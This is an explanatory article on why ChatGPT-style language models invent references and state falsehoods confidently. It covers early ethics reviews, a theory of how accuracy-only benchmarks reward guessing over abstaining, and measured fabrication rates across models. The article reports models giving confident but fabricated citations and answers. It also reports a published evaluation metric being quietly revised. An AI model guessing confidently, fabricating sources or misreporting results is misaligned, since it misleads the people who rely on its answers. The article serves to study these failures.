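# Fabricated citations, unverifiable answers and overreliance in ChatGPT-style language models

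## What early ethics reviews of ChatGPT warned about

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in ordinary prose, in November 2022. Within weeks, doctors, journal editors and ethicists were publishing warnings that it invented references, stated errors with confidence and gave answers that nobody could check. Some of them expected people to believe it anyway. Literature reviews soon collected and counted these warnings. The counts show fairly well what worried scholars in 2023, but they are much weaker evidence of how often these problems occurred.

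### How the first ChatGPT wrote an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training to capture patterns in text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains this process with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ...", for which the model has to supply the next word. Its first guesses are close to random, but they improve as training makes repeated small changes to the numbers over millions of sentences. The finished model writes an answer the same way, one word or piece of a word at a time. "Right", "around" and "back" would all fit the example, so the choice involves some chance, and the same question can get different answers.

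CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same account but cautions that the full story is more complex. ChatGPT, for example, was trained further. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked competing answers. The company used those rankings to steer the model towards the answers people preferred.

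The first ChatGPT could not query the web or a database while it answered, as a search-enabled model can. It produced a reference as it produced any other text, by generating a plausible surname, a year and a title in the style of the field. OpenAI's launch post admitted to "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". *What is ChatGPT?*, OpenAI's page of common questions about the early version, later told users that it had no internet connection and limited knowledge of events after 2021, and recommended that they check its answers.

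### Names for the failures

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible statement from a language model that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. The word covers several problems, and a reader needs a different check for each. Some examples below come from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind that illustrates each risk with a made-up exchange.

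| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A reference to a work that does not exist | A chatbot cites "VanDjik, 2021" to tell someone in a quarrelling couple that "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases. There is no such study. |
| Corrupted reference | A reference to a real work with wrong details, such as authors, year or identifier | A bibliography gives the DeepMind report its real title, but the year 2018 and a different first author. |
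| Unsupported citation | A citation to a real source that does not back the claim attached to it | A writer cites the DeepMind report for ChatGPT's error rate. The report came out a year before ChatGPT. |
| Unverifiable answer | An answer whose truth the reader cannot check from what the system provides | Someone with a sudden headache and double vision reads "you are probably just hungover", with no source and no reasons. |
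| Overreliance | Accepting a system's output when it is wrong | A chatbot states that people in the UK drive on the right, and a tourist does so. |

Searching for the title will usually expose a fabricated reference. If the reference is corrupted, the search may still lead to the real work, and the reader then has to notice that the details differ. Searching won't expose an unsupported citation, because the source is real and the details are correct. The reader can find the fault only by reading the source. People can also make the opposite mistake, underreliance, by rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

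### What the reviews counted

In work finished in the summer of 2021, Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and the effects of automation, unequal access and energy use. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They listed false information as observed but overreliance as only anticipated. They placed overreliance in a different area from false information and attributed it to people treating a fluent machine as if it were human. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a later survey of such schemes, includes a table for an updated version of the taxonomy that carries the same two labels. The survey used that taxonomy as its starting point, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited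 in their field.

The first large count of warnings about ChatGPT itself came from medicine. For *ChatGPT Utility in Healthcare Education, Research, and Practice*, Sallam (2023) searched PubMed and Google Scholar up to 16 February 2023, eleven weeks after the launch. He kept 60 records, including articles, letters and preprints, on health care, medical teaching and academic writing. Of these, 58 raised some concern and 51 named some benefit. The concerns included inaccurate content (20 records), bias (18), plagiarism (14) and citation problems (10).

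A few of the records were first-hand reports. Two case studies written with ChatGPT's help for a journal contest reported inaccurate citations, and one advised against using the tool because it cited works that did not exist. A preprint on practice cases for medical students reported the same problem. But Sallam grouped inadequate referencing with inaccurate referencing, so the ten records cannot all be counted as reports of invented citations.

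*Ethical Issues in Large Language Models* (Laakso, Kemell and Nurminen, 2024), a review from the University of Helsinki and Finland's Naval Academy, extends beyond medicine. It covers 116 peer-reviewed papers, selected from 1,647 results of searches made in June 2023. The researchers identified 434 separate ethical issues in these papers, sorted them into 39 categories, and grouped the categories under the seven requirements of a set of European guidelines for trustworthy AI. Bias was the most common concern, with 65 papers listed under biased data or outputs, compared with 27 under academic integrity and source tracking and 16 under inaccurate results. The 27 papers on integrity deal largely with machine-written manuscripts and how to detect them, and invented references have no category of their own.

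In a third review, *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare*, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024) began with 796 search results from July 2023 and ended with 53 records. Most of the concerns they found, including fairness, privacy and opaque systems, were familiar from older debates on AI in medicine. They singled out the tendency to produce convincing but inaccurate content as distinctive of language models. Their review adds little on references because they excluded work solely about academic writing. The emphasis looks similar in *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, where seven of 27 papers dealt mainly with bias and two with misinformation and integrity.

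### From a wrong answer to a harm

Weidinger and colleagues note in passing that incorrect output can be harmless and becomes a risk only under particular circumstances. In their example of the quarrelling couple, the danger comes from what the person does after reading about the invented study.

A model's error usually causes harm when it looks sound and a reader, without checking it, acts on it or passes it on, perhaps in an essay or a medical note, to someone with even less reason to be suspicious. Developers can try to make errors less frequent, designers can make them easier to notice and check, and journals and professional bodies can set the consequences for people who pass them on.

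Khlaif, Mousa and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential and Concerns of Using AI in Scientific Research*, used ChatGPT to write four versions of a paper on teachers' stress with new technology. They sent them to experienced academic reviewers without revealing that a machine had written them. The researchers could find only 8% of the listed references. The reviewers remarked on the fabrication and gave the reference lists lower marks than any other part. Even so, the fourth version averaged 5.61 out of 10 for citations and references, just above the 5.5 threshold for acceptance, and 7.08 for overall quality.

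Making a model more accurate does not necessarily reduce harm, because accuracy also changes how people behave. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, since people will come to depend on the better one. This is hard to support on error counts alone. Readers who believe everything the better model writes accept one error per hundred answers, while readers of the worse model would have to catch 49 of its 50 errors to do as well. The argument therefore depends on people asking a trusted system more questions, and more serious ones. Few people, for example, would ask about double vision if they knew the model was wrong half the time. This is plausible, but Weidinger and colleagues offered no data for it and qualified their claim with "arguably".

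### How far the counts can be trusted

All three literature reviews count how many publications mention a concern, so an editorial that repeats a common worry can add as much to the total as a test of the model. Sallam's finding that 20 of 60 records mentioned inaccuracy does not mean that a third of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Measured rates of fabrication come from other studies, which checked references one by one.

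Much of the material was commentary, especially in the two medical reviews. Sallam accepted any type of academic publication, including opinion pieces. Nineteen of his records were editorials or letters, four of which reported a conversation with ChatGPT. Another 20 were preprints, some of which tested the model, and the remaining 21 were a mix of exam results, commentaries and news features. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's table lists 53 records, of which 16 are empirical articles and 22 are preprints. Only three are both empirical and marked as peer reviewed.

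This criticism applies less to Laakso and colleagues, who excluded editorials, letters and preprints. But peer-reviewed papers did not always contain data. Of the 21 papers they listed on cheating and loss of learning, one of their most discussed topics, they found only three to be empirical. Khlaif and colleagues likewise described the writing on using ChatGPT to generate research as limited to opinions and discussions.

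The reviews are also not independent of each other, so some of their apparent agreement comes from counting the same text more than once. All three include an article by De Angelis and colleagues on the threat of an "AI-driven infodemic". A preprint review by Sallam is among the 53 records reviewed by Haltaufderheide and Ranisch, and the DeepMind group's taxonomy is among the 116 papers in the review from Finland.

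Each review also relied heavily on one person's reading. Sallam did all the screening and interpretation himself and named this as a limitation. It may explain an error in his tables, where the journal *Nature* appears to accept language models as authors, although his discussion correctly lists it among the journals that object. In the Finnish review, the first author did the analysis. In the third review, both authors tested the criteria on 10% of the search results, and the first author then screened the rest alone.

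In his review, published on 19 March 2023, Sallam found complaints in six records that ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that ChatGPT would get a web browser that cited its sources, at first for a small group of users. OpenAI presented the citations as a way for users to check answers, and so as a possible remedy for overreliance.

The two reviews from 2024 are based on searches from mid-2023. Of the 53 records in Haltaufderheide and Ranisch, ten list GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Many of the papers included by Laakso and colleagues date from 2021 and 2022 and concern still older models such as BERT and GPT-3. These texts can support the claim that language models produced false statements in 2023, but not a figure for any system now in use.

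The evidence is thinnest on overreliance. Sallam looked for 13 kinds of risk, and the closest to overreliance was a decline in clinical skills and critical thinking. Laakso and colleagues do not include it among their 39 categories, although they note under other headings that readers tend to judge a text by its overall look and that some users credit models with too much authority. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch do report a fear of overreliance among researchers, but the article they cite for it, by De Angelis and colleagues, is theoretical. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch also found hardly any real-world use in clinics, so there were hardly any clinicians whose reliance could have been measured. Weidinger and colleagues gave the risk its own entry, but they too called research on how people interact with powerful language systems sparse.

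Two papers in the Finnish collection did test how machine-generated text affects people, and they suggest different conclusions. One found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted users' own views. The other is titled "News from generative artificial intelligence is believed less". Later experiments on reliance tested whether readers would accept a chatbot's wrong answer, but neither of these papers did.

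## Why language models state falsehoods confidently

The early reviews documented that ChatGPT invented references but offered little explanation. This happens partly because a model without search puts a reference together one field at a time.

### How a model writes a reference

Suppose someone asks a model to cite an article about sleep among hospital nurses. References usually open with a surname, so the model writes one, most likely a surname that is common in texts about sleep. It then adds initials that often follow that surname, and a year. It builds the title from stock phrases of the field, such as "shift work" and "sleep quality". A nursing journal is likely to come next, followed by a volume number that suits the journal and the year. Even the digital identifier can look right, because a publisher's identifiers usually share their opening digits.

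A fabricated citation may name a real author and a real journal, and its title may describe exactly the study a researcher hopes to find. But the model never checks whether the article exists. It generates each part of the citation based on the parts before it, so after inventing a title, it names a journal that could plausibly have published the article.

The probability of the whole reference is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it, so small risks of error build up. If a model got each of six fields right nine times in ten, all six would be right only 53% of the time. Some of the failures would be corrupted references. The same process tends to give a correct reference for a very famous work, because the true continuation appears so often in the training text that it is also the most likely one.

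Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025 preprint). None of the chatbots searched the web. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three invented titles are plausible for a thesis in the field.

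Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to fitting a model to the statistics of language. They think it matters little that a model writes word by word, and so commits to a citation's author before there is a title, because human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### Errors from error-free text

The same four researchers published a revised version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The first half covers pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict the next word, and the second covers post-training, the later stages that turn that model into a chatbot.

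Falsehoods in the training text cause some errors, but the researchers prove that a base model should still be expected to generate falsehoods even if all the text is true. Their proof links writing a statement to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

For the judging task, imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. The language model itself serves as the judge. If it would generate a statement with a probability above a certain threshold, that counts as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". In slightly simplified notation, the bound is:

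**err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The model's error rate, meaning the probability that a statement it generates is false |
| m | The share of test statements that the model misjudges |
| V | The number of plausible statements that are valid, including "I don't know" |
| E | The number of plausible statements that are false; the threshold for a verdict of "valid" is a probability of 1/E |
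| δ | The model's miscalibration: the gap between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text |

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. The E falsehoods make up half of the test, so each one's share is 1/(2E). If the model misclassifies a falsehood as valid, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its share of the test. The model can also misclassify a valid statement by rating it too low. A calibrated model gives low-rated statements the same total probability as the training text does, and valid statements can account for at most V/E of it, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

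V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about half a percent. If the model misjudged 10% of the test statements and δ were 1%, it would have to generate falsehoods at least about 18.5% of the time.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a base model assigned too much total probability to its high-probability statements, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, so training pushes δ towards zero.

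A model can avoid all errors, but only if it is not calibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong. The preprint also describes a program that answers questions using a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from millions of examples, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, the researchers prove that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, perhaps in a single obituary, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

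The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A calibrated model gives answers like "I don't know" no more often than they appear in its training text, so it produces a date, which is almost always wrong.

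The full result has correction terms. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

**s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The corrections matter for small collections. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%, less δ. With one million examples it is only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound cannot be much improved. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between one-off facts and hallucination.

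This result explains invented references less well than it explains invented birthdays. Authors publicise their work, so an article's details usually appear on a home page, on the journal's site and in other reference lists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version that few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest, but do not test, that this may be because the network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would. Comparing fabrication rates across topics can help show whether rarity matters for references too.

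Letter counting offers a clear example of errors caused by a poor model. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, probably because language models handle text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than in letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer of one.

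### Whether the bound survives later training

The inequality also holds for a finished chatbot, but post-training can make δ large, which shrinks the guaranteed minimum, possibly to zero. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities were close to its actual success rate, but they matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

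A good chatbot can be expected to lose some calibration, because a model that abstains whenever it should is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. But calibration can also get worse without the model becoming more honest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala argued that post-training destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

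The theorem therefore cannot predict the error rate of any chatbot now in use. It explains why falsehoods first appear, but not why they persist through post-training.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues look for an explanation in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A model that abstains, or declines to answer because it does not know, gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer. If its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, and guessing would still be the better choice if the chance were only 3%.

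The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades chatbot answers on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

This can distort comparisons between models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, while GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 20.8% and abstained on most of the rest. Counting only the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini was right about 43% of the time and o4-mini about 21%.

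Search does not remove the incentive to guess. A search-enabled model will sometimes find nothing useful, and scoring by accuracy still favours guessing over admitting failure.

This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it is less clear that they are the main reason chatbots guess. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, but the researchers did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against their explanation, since OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy. Three of the four researchers also work or worked for OpenAI, and blaming the field's shared tests spreads responsibility beyond any one company.

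### Penalties and open rubrics

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns zero, then a guess with probability c of being right earns c − (1 − c)L points on average. With a 30% chance of being right and a penalty of 3 points, a model that guesses would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it should abstain.

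Guessing breaks even when c = L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence | Average score for a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

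(The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

Entrance exams for India's engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the scoring rule stated in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less damage than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. The researchers want open rubrics added to popular existing tests, because separate hallucination tests rarely make it onto the leaderboards that developers care about.

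When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and reached 21.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It had previously scored lower than o4-mini because it abstained on questions it could have answered correctly.

A larger experiment in February 2026 tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and compares the answers. If they are consistent, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows SimpleQA results without and with the safeguard. The error rates are calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

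| Model | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Errors, ordinary questions | Score, open rubric, no penalty | Score, open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

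On ordinary questions, the safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved every score. Abstention is pointless in the no-penalty column, so the researchers changed the safeguard there to pick the better of the two answers. The gains in that column show the benefit of fitting a method to a known rule and are not evidence that abstention can raise accuracy.

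The researchers also acknowledge a practical limit. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a model that abstains when it should if a question states the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when someone simply asks about a headache.

### How often leading models guess now

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that does penalise errors. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. At launch, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one to a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

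Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, whether it was wrong, partly right or made no attempt. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, so a model with a lower rate can still make more errors. For example, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets nine wrong and abstains on one has a hallucination rate of 90%. A model that answers 40 correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 50%, even though it makes more than three times as many errors.

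Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which readers can use to estimate the share of all questions each model got wrong.

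| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | between about 65% and 79% | between about 12% and 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The entries with "about" are calculations from rounded figures. Those for GPT-6.2 Astra are based only on its rank, which was second in accuracy behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort. These settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, and they can affect the results considerably. For example, on the firm's current results page, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of only 4% at medium effort.

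Progress has been uneven. An earlier OpenAI model had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. This means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so older and newer figures are not strictly comparable. On the revised test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

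Other measures are also called "hallucination rate". OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies. Both figures are too far below 50% to be measures of the same thing as AA-Omniscience.

### What abstention costs

A company might worry that people will abandon a chatbot that keeps answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say little about this beyond remarking that lower accuracy "impedes adoption". The worry is reasonable, since Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer or only a partial one to about half of the AA-Omniscience questions, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA. Both tests consist of hard questions, however, and everyday questions should produce far fewer refusals. None of these figures measures whether people keep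 using a product, so they don't settle the question.

The value of abstaining also depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on AA-Omniscience, 67 against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, because it answers more questions correctly. A penalty of 3 on the same results puts the two about level, in the low forties. With a penalty of 9, Fable falls to about −29 and Gemini 4 Argon leads with about 29. The models might have answered differently if told of the higher penalties, but the change in order shows that no single ranking suits both low-stakes and high-stakes uses.

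OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. It also argues that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can abstain, and that small models can avoid it too. AA-Omniscience offers some support for the last point, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on its current page, at 8%. A low rate alone does not make a model useful, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0%.

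### Confident wording and internal confidence

A chatbot's confident wording is poor evidence that its answer is right. Reference works state dates without hedging, and bibliography entries have no place for a word like "probably", so a model trained on such text will tend to write the same way.

A model's uncertainty can show when it answers the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each answer looks as definite as a correct one would, so a person who asks only once cannot tell from the answer that the model is guessing. Only the disagreement between the answers shows this, and the safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment looks for this kind of disagreement.

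The open-rubric experiment also suggests that models have some usable information about their own reliability. In all cases but one, they abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But they still did not abstain enough at penalties of 3 and 9 points, where all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage does not reliably solve the problem either. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy, and in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70%. Even perfect calibration would not prevent false answers, because a model that was wrong every time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer a confidence of 0%.

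The preprint mentions more natural ways of expressing doubt, such as leaving out a dubious detail or asking the user a question. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true answer about Kalai's birthday, but on a test that requires an exact date, "September 30" earns credit if it happens to be right. Researchers have run separate experiments on how users respond to hedged answers.

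## How often references are invented, in tests and in published papers

Some researchers have measured how often models invent references by asking for references and looking up each one. The invented share in these tests has ranged from zero to 95%. Others have searched published papers for references to works that do not exist. The share is below 2% in large collections of papers and preprints, presumably because authors take most of their references from elsewhere and catch some of the model's mistakes.

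### Tests of models up to 2025

Many later studies compare their results with the April 2023 figures in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews of the kind expected of first-year university students, on topics such as Brexit and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They looked for all 636 cited works in databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites, and browsed the relevant journal issue before calling an article fabricated. Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 55% did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414.

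Walters and Wilder counted a reference as real if both its title and authors matched or nearly matched an actual work. They counted a wrong year or journal as an error rather than a fabrication, and such errors were common. Only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited and GPT-4 invented 18%, but both models invented 70% of their book chapters, of which they cited only 33 in total. GPT-4 cost $20 a month at the time, so free users of ChatGPT got the less reliable model.

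Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave chatbots the harder task of finding trials for systematic reviews, which try to include every study that meets fixed criteria. They gave 2023 versions of three chatbots the criteria from 11 published reviews on shoulder injuries and asked for matching trials. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6%, and Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, 91.4%. Even the real references were seldom the right ones. GPT-4 gave 119 references in total, and only 16 appeared in the reviews it was supposed to reproduce.

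In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a general and a specialised literature review on each of three mental disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references (20%): 4 of 68 for depression, 17 of 60 for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

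The specialised reviews dealt with digital treatments. For binge eating, GPT-4o invented 11 of 24 references in the specialised review and 6 of 36 in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower rate, with 4 of 17 references invented, compared with 10 of 31 in the general one. Each of these figures comes from a single review, so one bad reference list could explain much of the difference. The contrast between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of review, though it still depends on only six texts.

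Linardon and colleagues also checked where the references' digital identifiers led. Of the 33 invented references that had one, 21 led to a real article on something else. A link that opens a journal page therefore does not confirm that the cited work exists.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science. Their software looked up the titles of about 332,000 references and found no match for half. The share without a match ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%, GPT-5 at 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59%. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and found only eight misjudged, so matching errors explain little of this. They warn that people drafting an argument rarely ask for 30 references at a time, and that these rates don't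 represent everyday use.

### Tests of newer models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten models, most of them small or cheap versions, on 69,557 references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share of references that were invented ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did far better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (49%).

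In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked each of three chatbots for ten references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. They ran the test on 10 March 2026 with web search switched off and told the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one. DeepSeek-V3 had invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. GPT-5.3's rate is higher than the one Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4 in 2023, but they had asked about broad, familiar topics, whereas Seifi and Seyfi asked for specialist articles from 2020 or later.

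Models seem to invent fewer references when they can search the web. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment, five times each, in February and March 2026, with web search available. They classed 195 of the 2,736 references, or 7%, as fabricated. But ChatGPT was not required to search, and the researchers did not record when it did. An earlier test of the small GPT-4o mini on similar questions had found a rate of 7.9%, so the low rate may be due as much to the subject as to the search.

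*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) covers systems from mid-2025. Of 641 references that a human search had not found, 22 were fabricated. Gemini produced 21 of these and GPT-4o produced one. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches in many steps before writing a long report with citations, produced none.

Corrupted references remain common even in these better results. In the orthopaedic test, only 49% of the references were correct in every detail, and only 28 of the 350 answers had a fully correct reference list. In the physics test, 64% of the references pointed to a real work but got some detail wrong. ChatGPT Deep Research did best, with 78% of its references fully correct.

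OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the tests from March 2026 describe models that it has replaced.

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from differences between models. But the same model can also get very different results in different tests.

| Model | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20%, in reviews of three mental disorders (Linardon and colleagues) | 50–60%, in references for 10,000 papers from many disciplines |
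| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14%, in computer science (Xu and colleagues) | 29%, in four fields (Naser) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46%, in computer science (Xu and colleagues) | 34%, in four fields (Naser) |

The higher figure for GPT-4o comes from a 2025 test of 274,000 references, described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). DeepSeek did better in the first test and Llama in the second, so one test cannot simply have been harder than the other.

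In the test by Xu and colleagues, the share of references that were invented varied by topic, from an average of 29% for computational linguistics to 80% for digital libraries. DeepSeek, the best model overall, invented 3% of its references in computer vision and 53% in a catch-all category. Models do worse on works that appear rarely in their training text, and Niimi (2025), cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), found that references to highly cited works were more accurate.

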